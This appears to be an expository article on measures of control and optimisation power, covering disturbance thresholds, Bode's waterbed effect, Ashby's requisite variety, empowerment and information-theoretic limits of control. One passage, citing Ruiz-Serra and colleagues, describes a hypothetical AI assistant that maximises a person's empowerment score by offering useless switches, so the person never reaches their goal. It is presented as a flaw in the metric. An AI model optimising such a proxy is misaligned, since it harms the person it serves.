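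A system can look healthy in a state where it can't hold off a persistent disturbance. In a chemical tank whose reaction speeds up as it warms and slows as it cools, each degree of deviation from the target pushes the temperature further away by 0.1 °C per hour. The tank has the same actuator as the room, with a limit of 2 °C per hour, and faces disturbances of up to 1.5 °C per hour. The operators accept any temperature within 10 °C of the target. When the tank is 5 °C too warm, the reaction contributes 0.5 °C per hour and the largest disturbance 1.5, which together equal the actuator's limit. At 6 °C too warm, the tank is still within the accepted band, but a persistent disturbance of 1.5 °C per hour will drive it out, and no control law can prevent that. The safe set therefore extends only 5 °C either side of the target, half the width of the accepted band.

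Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for the size of disturbance beyond which no control law can keep a system within its band. For a system with one variable that is passively stable, this threshold is the rate at which the variable returns on its own from the edge of the band, plus the actuator's limit. In the walled room that is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 °C per hour, the same as before. For an unstable system, the threshold does not depend on the width of the band. The tank can hold off disturbances of just under 2 °C per hour whether the operators allow a deviation of 1 degree or 10, provided the regulator acts quickly, because a larger deviation is harder to reverse.

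If the regulator acts in discrete steps, the threshold for an unstable system is lower still. Trodden and colleagues consider an attacker who injects false commands. Cancelling the actuator completely would take a disturbance as strong as the actuator, but if deviations grow by 20% per step, anything above 1/1.2 of that strength, or 83%, is enough to make control impossible. No control law works above the thresholds these formulas give, but in more complicated systems control can become impossible somewhat below them. In one of the team's examples, a mass pushed along a line, the exact threshold was slightly lower than the formula's.

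A longer time between readings can also reduce the tolerable disturbance. Suppose the thermostat in the room without walls reads the temperature once an hour and holds the heater's output constant in between. Any push above 1 °C per hour can then cross a 1 °C band before the next reading, so even the best control law tolerates only 1 °C per hour, and half the heater's power does nothing to raise that limit. With readings every half hour, the limit returns to 2 °C per hour.

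The field has separate names for the two figures from the walled room, 1.1 and 2.1. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) distinguishes *controlled* invariance, where the regulator may choose any permitted action, from *positive* invariance, where the system's behaviour is fixed. A paper that reports a safe set should specify which kind it is. In either case, better hardware does not lower the measure. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) shows that a controlled safe set remains safe if the actuator gains new responses or the range of disturbances shrinks.

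### Several disturbances at once

A room's temperature can only be too high or too low. In a system with more variables, two disturbances that appear equally strong can differ greatly in how hard they are to counter. Skogestad and Wolff, in *Controllability Measures for Disturbance Rejection*, define the *maximum disturbance range* as the largest disturbance for which every output stays within its allowed error while every input stays within its limits. They calculate it for a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The operator tries to control the purity of the products at both ends by changing how much liquid flows back in at the top and how fast the bottom boils.

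Skogestad and Wolff consider five disturbances to the column. Without control, each disturbance at its expected size would throw off the top purity by about 8 or 9 times the allowed error and the bottom purity by about 11 or 12 times. With control, the column can tolerate four of them at 16 to 20 times their expected size, but only 2.66 times the expected change in feed rate. The expected change is 20%, so the limit is a change of about 53%.

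The cause is that each input changes the two purities in nearly the same proportion, so the operator can easily move both together but can hardly change one relative to the other. The most effective combination of inputs has 142 times the effect of the least effective one. Countering a change in feed rate requires some of the least effective combination, and countering the other disturbances requires much less of it.

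When all five disturbances occur together, the column tolerates only 1.86 times their expected sizes. Someone who tested them one at a time would overestimate its capacity even for the worst of them. The calculation uses a steady-state model of the column, so it leaves out how quickly the disturbances arrive.

### Scoring the effort instead of the limit

Engineers sometimes need to compare places to put an actuator before anyone has designed a control law. For this they have a family of scores called the *degree of disturbance rejection*. Lee and Park (2025), in *Steady-State Disturbance-Rejection Controllability for LTI Systems with Rigid-Body Mode*, give the definition, which they credit to Kang and colleagues. The system obeys

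dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Dw

where x is now a list of variables, u a list of control inputs and w a list of disturbances. The matrix A describes how the system evolves unaided, B how the inputs act on it and D how the disturbances do. The disturbance is white noise, which fluctuates at random with no pattern over time, and its strength is S_w. The degree of disturbance rejection over a time t is then

ρ(t) = the minimum over u of E[∫ uᵀu dτ], with x = 0 at both the start and the end

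The integral runs from 0 to t, uᵀu is the sum of the squared inputs, and E is the average over all possible noise paths. So ρ is the least control energy needed, on average, to bring the system back to where it began, and a smaller value is better. In closed form, ρ(t) = tr(W⁻¹Σ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, W measures how far the inputs can move each variable for a given energy, and Σ measures how far the noise scatters the variables.

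Lee and Park apply this measure to nine equal masses in a row, joined by springs and dampers. They disturb each mass in turn and try the actuator in all nine positions. The best position is always on the disturbed mass itself. The worst is nearly always on the middle mass, which stays still in the chain's slowest oscillation, so an actuator there cannot affect that oscillation.

The score has serious gaps as a measure of optimisation power. In the heated room, with u in °C per hour, W and Σ are identical except for the factor S_w, so ρ = S_w. The result is the same with or without walls, and whether the heater's limit is 0.6 or 2, because the definition contains no limit on the actuator. A tester can include the limit by measuring u as a fraction of full output, as Skogestad and Wolff do with their inputs. This makes the small heater's score 11 times worse than the large one's. The definition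 also requires the system to be on target only at the end, so the room could leave its band on the way. And the closed form gives the energy needed by a controller that knows all the noise in advance, which no thermostat does.

### Why suppressing some disturbances amplifies others

In the walled room, a sharper control law raised the tolerable disturbance from 1.1 to 2.1 °C per hour with no apparent drawback, because the heater responded instantly. Underfloor heating responds gradually. The table assumes that its output closes 63% of the gap to the commanded level in the first hour, and that the room has no walls. It gives the largest disturbance that leaves the temperature swinging by no more than 1 °C either way, once the swings have become regular. Each rhythm is a smooth wave that alternately warms and cools the room.

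| Rhythm of the disturbance | Regulator off | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One cycle in 24 hours | 0.26 | 0.94 | 1.89 |
| One cycle in 8 hours | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| One cycle in 4 hours | 1.57 | 1.15 | 0.88 |

The room tolerates a daily cycle twice as large under the sharper law as under the original one, and seven times as large as with no regulator. The order is reversed for the four-hour cycle, and the room does best with the regulator off, because much of the heat triggered while the room is cold arrives when it is already warming up. Tests that used only steady disturbances would not reveal this reversal.

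Changing the law can move the problem to other rhythms but can't remove it. The proof is a result that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945. Let |S(ω)| be the size of the temperature swing with the regulator on, divided by its size with the regulator off, for a disturbance of frequency ω. Where |S| is below 1 the regulator helps, and where it is above 1 it does harm. For the sharper law, |S| is 0.14 at one cycle a day and 1.78 at one cycle in four hours. As Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, state the result,

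∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

with the integral running over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where the regulator helps and positive where it harms, so the two areas must be equal. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another.

The theorem's conditions concern the loop gain L, the factor by which a signal changes each time it goes round the loop. The loop gain determines S through the formula S = 1/(1 + L).

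- The loop is linear and its properties don't change over time. A saturated heater breaks this condition, so the theorem applies only to disturbances that keep it below its limit.
- The system is stable with the regulator on.
- L is a ratio of two polynomials in the frequency variable s, and the one underneath has a degree at least two higher than the one on top. In practice this means that the loop's response fades quickly for fast signals.
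- L has no unstable poles, meaning that nothing in the loop runs away when left alone.

The underfloor system meets these conditions, with L = k/(s(s + 1)). The s comes from the room and the s + 1 from the heater's lag. The original room has L = k/s, whose denominator is one degree too low for the third condition. For that case Emami-Naeini and de Roover give −πk/2 instead of zero, and the instant heater does reduce disturbances at every frequency. Such loops are idealisations, since real sensors and actuators have lags. Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, calls a peak of |S| above 1 unavoidable in practice.

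If a system is unstable and its deviations grow by themselves at a rate p, the integral equals πp, so the harm has to exceed the help. For the chemical tank, with p = 0.1 per hour, the integral is 0.31. In principle, a designer can make the harm negligible at every frequency by spreading it over an endless range of high frequencies, but this takes a regulator that responds accurately to extremely fast signals. With a realistic limit on speed, the harm is concentrated in a peak just below that limit. Measuring the disturbance directly is a better way around the problem. A heating system with an outdoor thermometer can act before the room's temperature changes, and Bode's integral applies only to the part of its response that depends on an error in that temperature.

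Living systems face the same trade-off. *Cell lineage branching as a strategy for proliferative control* models how tissues regulate their growth through feedback on dividing cells. In this model, feedback reduces slow disturbances to the cell population but amplifies fast ones, and stronger feedback increases both effects. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* finds the amplification at middle frequencies in a similar model, and calls the trade-off a "conservation of robustness". A biologist comparing feedback strengths in such a tissue would therefore rank the strongest first if the test used only slow disturbances, but last if it used middle frequencies.

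## Counting the responses a system has available

A regulator can be strong enough to counter every disturbance it meets and still lack a suitable response to most of them, like a powerful furnace that can only be on or off. Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956) limits what a regulator can achieve with a given number of different responses, however strong they are.

### Ashby's game

Ashby presented regulation as a game between two players, the disturbance D and the regulator R. D first chooses a row of a table. R sees the choice and then chooses a column, and the entry where the row and column meet is the outcome. R aims to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible over all of D's moves.

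In this table, D chooses among nine kinds of weather and R among the three settings of a heat pump. Each outcome is the net effect on the room's temperature, w + u, in °C per hour. The bold entries show one good strategy for R.

| Weather | Cool at 3 | Off | Heat at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −7 | −4 | **−1** |
| −3 | −6 | −3 | **0** |
| −2 | −5 | −2 | **1** |
| −1 | −4 | **−1** | 2 |
| 0 | −3 | **0** | 3 |
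| 1 | −2 | **1** | 4 |
| 2 | **−1** | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | **0** | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | **1** | 4 | 7 |

R has reduced nine kinds of weather to three outcomes, and no way of playing would leave fewer. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so whenever R gives two kinds of weather the same reply, their outcomes differ. With nine kinds of weather and only three replies, R must give the same reply to at least three kinds, which produce three different outcomes. The same argument works for any table whose columns contain no repeats. If D has r moves and R has c, at least r/c outcomes remain, rounded up to a whole number.

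With variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where V_O, V_D and V_R are the base-2 logarithms of the number of outcomes, disturbances and replies. For the heat pump, this gives 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits, which is the logarithm of three. Doubling the number of replies lowers the limit by one bit. Ashby's slogan for this was "only variety can destroy variety", and one of his illustrations was a press photographer. If twenty subjects all need different combinations of exposure and focus, the camera must have at least twenty settings.

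The law applies to people as well as machines. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1991, first published in 1958) suggested that a team of n people might have a limit n times as high as one person's, but only if the team is organised efficiently.

Ashby regarded the tenth theorem in Shannon's 1948 paper as a special case of his law. In Shannon's set-up, an observer compares the message sent with the message received and sends corrections over a second channel. The corrections can't remove more uncertainty than the second channel can carry. On the telegraph line where one symbol in a hundred arrives wrong, the second channel needs a capacity of at least 0.081 bits per symbol. In regulation, the disturbance corresponds to the noise, the regulator to the correction channel, and a constant target to the message. Shannon also proved that a correction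 channel with enough capacity can remove nearly all the errors. Ashby's law doesn't guarantee success in this way, so a regulator with enough variety may still fail.

### Variety without strength

Suppose a heater has a thousand evenly spaced settings from −0.6 to 0.6 °C per hour, which gives it 9.97 bits of variety. In a storm that cools the room by 1.5 °C per hour, its best setting still leaves the room cooling by 0.9 °C per hour. A heat pump whose only settings are −1.5, 0 and 1.5 has 1.585 bits of variety and cancels the storm exactly. This is consistent with the law, which gives the smallest number of outcomes that any table of a given size could leave. The entries in a particular regulator's table determine whether it reaches that minimum and whether its outcomes include the target. Enough variety is therefore necessary for regulation but not sufficient. R also has to know D's move.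 If it has poor information about the disturbance, it does worse than the best result the count allows, by an amount that depends on the mutual information between disturbance and response.

The count also doesn't measure how far the outcomes are from the target. If the heat pump in the table could heat or cool at only 1 °C per hour instead of 3, it could still reduce the nine kinds of weather to three outcomes, −3, 0 and 3. But in weather of −2, it would have to cool a room that the weather was already cooling, so that the result matched the −3 it gets by staying off in weather of −3. The average size of the net push would be 2 °C per hour. If the pump always worked against the weather instead, there would be seven different outcomes, but the average push would be only 1.33 °C per hour.

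A more useful count is the number of disturbances the regulator can counter with an acceptable outcome. If the occupants accept a net push of up to 1 °C per hour in either direction, the strong pump can counter all nine kinds of weather and the weak pump five, although both have three settings. Ashby's account of survival also depends on acceptable outcomes, since an organism has to keep variables such as temperature and blood volume within survivable limits.

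Chin and colleagues broaden the term "requisite variety" to account for strength. In their usage, a system can lack requisite variety because it has too little force, reacts too slowly or can't reach the place where it needs to act. This covers the heater in the storm, but they give no count or bound for the broader notion, so it works better as a checklist of ways to fail than as a measure.

Variety also depends on what the observer can distinguish, so a figure for it means little without the resolution of the instruments. Ashby's example is a signalling post with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer nearby can distinguish 64 combinations, but one too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. In the heated room, if an observer divides each of the nine kinds of weather into two, the minimum number of outcomes the law allows with three replies rises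 from three to six, although neither the weather nor the heat pump has changed. And if the thermometer reads to the nearest 0.1 °C, running the feeble heater for an hour in calm weather at each of its thousand settings produces only 13 different readings, or 3.70 bits.

### Buffering and the bacterium

Some disturbances lose their variety without meeting any response. A tortoise's shell turns many kinds of bite and blow into the same negligible effect on the tissue inside. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, call this buffering. They use it against a popular version of Ashby's law, according to which a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their second counterexample is a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons. It has only two actions, which are to increase or decrease its rate of random movement,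 yet it copes with a complex environment. They state the law with an extra term:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − K

where K is the variety that buffering removes. Ashby had derived a term of this kind in 1956 by relaxing the condition on the table. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, a single reply can bring k disturbances to the same outcome, and the limit falls by log₂ k bits.

Suppose insulation cuts every push on the room to a third, and the occupants notice only the nearest whole degree per hour. Weather of −4, −3 and −2 now produces pushes of −1.33, −1 and −0.67, which all feel the same to them. The nine kinds of weather form three such groups, so K = log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits before the heat pump does anything. A pump with outputs of −1, 0 and 1 can remove the other 1.585 bits, and the occupants then notice no push at all. If they measured the push exactly, they would still count nine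 different pushes through the insulated wall, and K would be zero. An exact count therefore gives K = 0 for any insulation that shrinks disturbances without merging them, however much it helps.

Like passive stability, buffering doesn't count towards the regulator's optimisation power. A tester can measure buffering by holding the regulator's response fixed and counting the outcomes that remain.

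The bacterium is harder to explain this way. Suppose food can lie in any of eight directions (3 bits of variety) and the bacterium always reaches it. Its two actions account for 1 bit, so K has to be at least 2. Principia Cybernetica Web attributes the difference to the bacterium's blind movements, which usually bring it somewhere favourable. That makes the inequality hold, but if a tester fixed the bacterium's response so that it moved about at a constant rate, it would wander past the food as readily as towards it, and the tester would find little buffering.

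A better explanation may be that the bacterium chooses repeatedly. If it chooses between its two actions twenty times on the way to the food, it has about a million possible sequences, or 20 bits. The law applies to sequences as well as single moves, if the tester counts disturbances and responses over the same period. The law seems to fail when the tester counts the bacterium's actions at one moment but its disturbances over a lifetime.

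### Empowerment

All of these examples have a fixed target. Ashby pointed out that a regulator able to produce any outcome against any disturbance also gives complete control to whoever sets its target. For the weather in the table, a heat pump needs nine settings, from −4 to 4, to hold the net push at zero. With eleven, from −5 to 5, it could hold the push at −1, 0 or 1, whichever the occupants chose. This suggests measuring a system by how many different results it can bring about.

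In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure of this kind, which they named empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own sensor:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor's reading at the end of the sequence, and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions of A. E is Shannon's channel capacity, with the actions as the signal sent and the sensor reading as the signal received. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the sensor can distinguish.

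Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on a grid of square cells. At each step it can move left, right, forward or back, or stay where it is, and its sensor measures its position.

| Position | Steps | Distinct results | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 1 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Dead end | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Open floor | 2 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Open floor | 5 | 61 | 5.93 |

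The agent still has five actions in the corner, but two of them run into walls, which has the same result as staying still. Counting actions would miss this difference between the corner and the open floor.

On the open floor, the five results match the pushes the agent can undo, so it can always reverse a disturbance that moves it by at most one cell. If a disturbance can move it by up to two cells, there are 13 possible displacements, and by Ashby's law a single step in reply must leave at least three different final positions. The true minimum is four, because no two of the four farthest displacements can be brought to the same cell with one step each.

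*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why the measure uses a capacity instead of something easier to compute. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one result and the last leads to another. Counting the actions gives 6.64 bits. If the agent chooses every action equally often, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because the second result rarely occurs. The capacity is 1 bit, which is the right figure for an agent that can bring about two results, and the agent achieves it by choosing the last action half the time.

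Sensor noise lowers the figure, to 0.919 bits if one report in a hundred is wrong. Weather that the agent can't predict also lowers it, because the original definition has the agent commit to its whole sequence of actions in advance. This form of empowerment therefore leaves out what a regulator gains by responding to events as they happen.

### How much of the score comes from the sensor

Empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box, because it could now bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. When they removed the box's position from the sensor, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box.

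The sensor also limits empowerment. In *Empowerment*, another paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave an agent a sensor that reported its rough bearing to a signal source. The sensor had 16 possible readings, so empowerment could not exceed 4 bits. The agent could move up to four cells in each direction at every step. At the starting points farthest from the source, its empowerment after four steps was only 2.81 bits, because it couldn't travel far enough to change the bearing much. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, with just four actions to choose from, empowerment reached 4 bits at all six starting points they tried, so a stronger actuator could not have raised it further.

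Many actuators have a continuous range of outputs. For these, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) limits the average power of the actions and assumes some random error in the sensor, without which the capacity would be infinite. For a single action, the formula is

E = ½ log₂(1 + a²/s²)

where a is the largest root-mean-square output and s is the standard deviation of the sensor's error. The table applies this to the small and large heaters, each running for one hour in calm weather in the room without walls. It treats each heater's limit as a limit on its root-mean-square output, which is slightly looser than a real heater's limit.

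| Heater | Sensor error 0.1 °C | Sensor error 0.01 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Limit 0.6 °C per hour | 2.60 bits | 5.91 bits |
| Limit 2 °C per hour | 4.32 bits | 7.64 bits |

A heater's strength now affects its score, and with the same sensor the large heater scores about 1.7 bits more than the small one. But the small heater with the good sensor scores 5.91 bits, compared with 4.32 for the large heater with the poor sensor, even though the small heater still could not counter the storm. Anyone comparing actuators by empowerment should give them the same sensor.

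*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of an agent and its surroundings together, for a given time horizon, resolution and energy use. It also proposes a measure of empowerment per joule. Because this measures efficiency, a weak heater could easily score higher than a strong one.

### Leaving out the goal

The definition of empowerment doesn't refer to a target. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single quantity that could guide any organism, whatever its body or surroundings. They argued that evolution can't prepare an animal for every situation, because the feedback it gives through death is too sparse. Sugar near a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and money in a bank account each give the organism more options. When an agent has no more specific guidance, they advise it to "keep your options open". *Empowerment*, a survey of this research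 by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

Because empowerment leaves out the goal, a tester can calculate it without first identifying the controlled variable. It measures available power, so a heater's score doesn't fall if the heater stays off all summer.

Empowerment counts useless influence as much as useful influence. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge this drawback with the example of an agent that lives in the dark and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. The flash adds to the agent's empowerment whether or not it is useful.

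In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show how misleading the score can be. In their example, an AI assistant chooses between two interfaces for a person who has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. They measure empowerment over everything that happens in those steps, not just the final state, and let each action depend on what has happened so far.

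- The first interface is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight possibilities. Three steps give 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits.
- The second interface lets the person reach whichever goal they have. Any of the four goals can come about at any of the three steps, or none may come about at all. That makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

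An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would never reach a goal. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

A tester who knows the controlled variable can correct this error by restricting the sensor to that variable. If the sensor reports only which goal the person has reached, the board of switches scores zero and the second interface still scores 3.70 bits. In the heated room, the sensor should report only the temperature, not the lights on the thermostat's display.

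This correction doesn't detect crossed wires. A heat pump that cools when the thermostat calls for heat can produce the same results as a correctly wired one, so its empowerment is the same. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find a similar fault in what they call goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. If two goals are equally likely, and an interface delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way unrelated to the goal, goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Swapping the two controls leaves it at 0.9 bits, even though the person then never gets what they want.

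Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a system needs a minimum level of empowerment to be able to attain a range of goals. If a person can attain any of four mutually exclusive goals with certainty, for example, their empowerment must be at least log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A low empowerment score can therefore show that a system won't reach many of its targets reliably, but a high score doesn't guarantee that it will reach them. Like requisite variety, empowerment is necessary but not sufficient for steering towards different targets.

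The interfaces are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures on 50,000 randomly generated situations, in 1,000 groups of 50. Each situation had eight actions and five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 was goal revelation. The rank correlation between empowerment and the ability to attain goals was 0.58, so the two measures ranked a pair of situations from the same group in the same order about 79% of the time. The situations favoured agreement because they included no useless outcomes and no crossed controls. The measures could agree much less for a real system with many of both.

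## Separating what information buys from what the environment does unaided

Some of a regulator's success may come from passive stability, or from a response that would have helped whatever state the room was in, and only the rest requires information.

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how large the rest can be. For a single step of control,

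ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

where X is the state before the regulator acts, A is its action and Y is the state afterwards.

- **ΔH** is H(X) − H(Y), the entropy that the policy removes. It is negative if the final state is more spread out than the first.
- **ΔH_blind** is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove with the same actuator in the same environment, starting from any distribution of X at all. It includes whatever the environment does unaided.
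- **I(X;A)** is the mutual information between the starting state and the action. It is zero for a blind policy.

Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the blind maximum. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without responding to it, so their effect counts towards the blind term. The headphones sample the incoming sound and play its inverse, which requires information about the sound.

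Like Ashby's count of outcomes, entropy does not depend on the target, so the temperature of a room that is always five degrees too cold has an entropy of zero. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy only as a prerequisite for control.

### The proof

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd gave a second proof, which shows where each term comes from. *Proof Explained* goes through it more slowly.

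1. Pick one action, a, and consider only the occasions when the sighted policy takes it. On those occasions the starting state has some distribution, with entropy H(X|a).
2. A blind policy that always took a, starting from that distribution, would get the same results. So the entropy removed on those occasions is at most the blind maximum: H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ ΔH_blind.
3. Average over all the actions, weighting each by how often the policy takes it. This gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_blind.
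4. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_blind.
5. Subtract both sides from H(X). The left side becomes ΔH. The right side becomes ΔH_blind + H(X) − H(X|A), and the last two terms are the mutual information I(X;A).

The argument depends on the second step, which treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones, each used in the states where the policy selects it. Touchette and Lloyd also prove that a blind policy gains nothing by choosing its action at random, so one can find the blind maximum by trying each action on its own.

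### A room where the limit is exact

Suppose a room's deviation is equally likely to be any of the eight whole numbers from −4 to 3 °C, which is 3 bits of entropy, and a heat pump can shift it by any whole number of degrees. Suppose also that the deviations wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that one degree up from 3 is −4. Real rooms don't do this, but the assumption ensures that a shift only rearranges the eight values and never merges two of them. A blind policy therefore can't remove any entropy, so getting from 3 bits to 1 takes at least 2 bits of information.

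Two bits are also enough, because a sensor can use them to report which of four pairs the deviation belongs to: −4 and −3, −2 and −1, 0 and 1, or 2 and 3. The pump then shifts that pair onto 0 and 1, which leaves two equally likely values, or 1 bit.

Touchette and Lloyd define a regulator's efficiency as the entropy it removes beyond what a blind policy would, divided by the information it uses. The efficiency here is 2/2 = 1, but a poor control law can bring it below 1. Suppose the deviation and the sensor's error are both Gaussian, with standard deviations of 2 °C and 1 °C respectively. The reading then carries ½ log₂(1 + 4) = 1.16 bits. If the pump cancels the whole reading, only the sensor's error remains, so the standard deviation halves and the regulator removes 1 bit, an efficiency of 0.86. If the pump allows for the sensor's error by cancelling only 80% of the reading, the standard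 deviation falls to 0.89 °C, the regulator removes 1.16 bits and the efficiency is 1.

An unreliable actuator also wastes information. If the pump in the wrap-around room overshoots by one degree half the time, even a perfect sensor leaves two possible outcomes, so 3 bits of information remove only 2 bits of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd use the term "control loss" for the uncertainty that remains when the starting state and the action are both known. They prove that, with the best choice of actions, this loss can't exceed the entropy of the noise, which here is 1 bit.

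### A guessing game where the limit is loose

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses a game in which a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, each equally likely. The player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to minimise the output's entropy.

A blind player should enter anything except 00000. If the player always enters 11111, the output 00000 has probability 2/32, 11111 never occurs, and the other 30 strings keep probability 1/32 each. The entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who can see the first bit copies it and fills in the rest with ones, which makes a match twice as likely. The same strategy works for any number of visible bits.

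| Bits seen | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Information the theorem requires (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column is the entropy removed minus the most a blind player can remove, which *Proof Explained* shows to be 1 bit. A blind player removes this much when the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, because entering 11111 then always produces 00000.

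Someone who observed only the strings and outputs therefore could not tell that a player was seeing three of the five bits. For a player who sees four, the theorem guarantees only 1.17 bits. *Proof Explained* suggests two ways to get a tighter figure. The first is to use H(Y|A) instead of H(Y), which raises the figure to about 3.06 bits. This requires knowing the player's entries, and an observer who knows them could usually work out the mutual information directly. The second is to have the computer pick only strings that end in 1. The player who sees four bits then always matches, removes all 4 bits of entropy, and must be using at least 3.

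Information can also be wasted, as with the heat pump's crossed wires. A player who sees all five bits but enters the opposite of each one never matches, and so does slightly worse than the best blind player.

### Why the baseline is so generous

The blind maximum covers every possible starting distribution, including ones that never occur. In the game, it counts what the blind player could achieve against a computer that picks between only two strings. The effect is much larger if the room's deviations stop at −4 and 3 instead of wrapping around. A blind pump that always heats by seven degrees then pushes all eight deviations up to 3, so the blind maximum is 3 bits, the most entropy that eight values can have. A thermostat that brings every deviation to zero also removes 3 bits. The theorem's lower bound on the thermostat's information is therefore zero, although choosing the right shift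 each time takes 3 bits. Entropy doesn't reflect that the blind pump leaves the room three degrees too warm every day.

The inequality would be false if the baseline were instead the best blind policy for the actual starting distribution. *Proof Explained* shows this with a harsher version of the guessing game, in which a wrong entry makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. Suppose the computer picks between two such strings with equal chance. A player who sees which one it is enters it and gets 00000, removing 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information. A blind player is wrong half the time, which raises the output entropy from 1 bit to 3.48, so the blind policy removes −2.48 bits. With that figure as the baseline, the theorem would limit the sighted player to removing −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but the sighted player removes 1 bit.

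The second step of the proof explains the failure. Once the sighted player has seen the string, the starting distribution for that action contains only one string, and a blind policy does very well on it. The baseline therefore has to cover every starting distribution that could result from having information. In the harsher game, the blind maximum over all starting distributions is zero, and the inequality holds exactly.

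Replacing entropy with an average score, such as the occupants' comfort, doesn't fix the theorem. Some pair of starting state and action produces the largest possible improvement in the score, and a blind policy that always takes that action achieves this improvement if the room always starts in that state. No sighted policy can average more, so the blind maximum limits every policy and the information term is unnecessary.

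### How one bit can unlock many

The theorem's one-to-one ratio between bits holds only against this generous baseline. The agent-foundations researcher John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can make possible. Wentworth gave the system a random goal and measured optimisation as the number of bits someone could learn about that goal from the outcome. The conjecture was that observing k more bits would allow at most k more bits of optimisation.

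There is no upper limit on how many bits of optimisation a system can gain from each bit it observes. Suppose a system can send a million-bit message, but the message gets through only if the system also supplies a random 50-bit password. Without the password, it has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing correctly, so on average it conveys about a billionth of a bit. With the password, it conveys a million bits, or 20,000 for each bit observed, and a longer message would raise that ratio further. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* points out that real locks work the same way. A safe's combination is short but has a large effect because someone has already built the safe.

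The same thing happens with entropy. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms, each independently and equally likely to be at its target temperature or one degree too cold. A coin toss decides which of two switches works. The working switch brings every room to its target, and the other does nothing. The regulator can press only one.

| Policy | Average entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|
| Blind, always presses the left switch | 500 |
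| Sighted, knows which switch works | 1,000 |

One bit of information has removed 500 extra bits of entropy. This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their baseline includes a building where the left switch always works. A blind policy removes 1,000 bits there, so the theorem allows a policy with one bit of information to remove up to 1,001. But for a fixed starting distribution, the extra entropy a regulator removes can be far larger than the information it uses. A tester who treated those 500 bits as a measure of the regulator's knowledge would overestimate it by a factor of 500.

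### A baseline with the same actions and the same start

A different way of comparing the two policies brings the figure back to one bit. The *relative entropy* of a distribution P from another distribution Q, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is large when P often produces outcomes that are rare under Q. *Do-Divergence* uses it to compare a regulator's outcomes with those of a blind copy, which takes each action equally often but without regard to what the regulator observes. If P is the distribution of outcomes for the regulator and P_copy is the distribution for the copy, then

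D(P‖P_copy) ≤ I(O;A)

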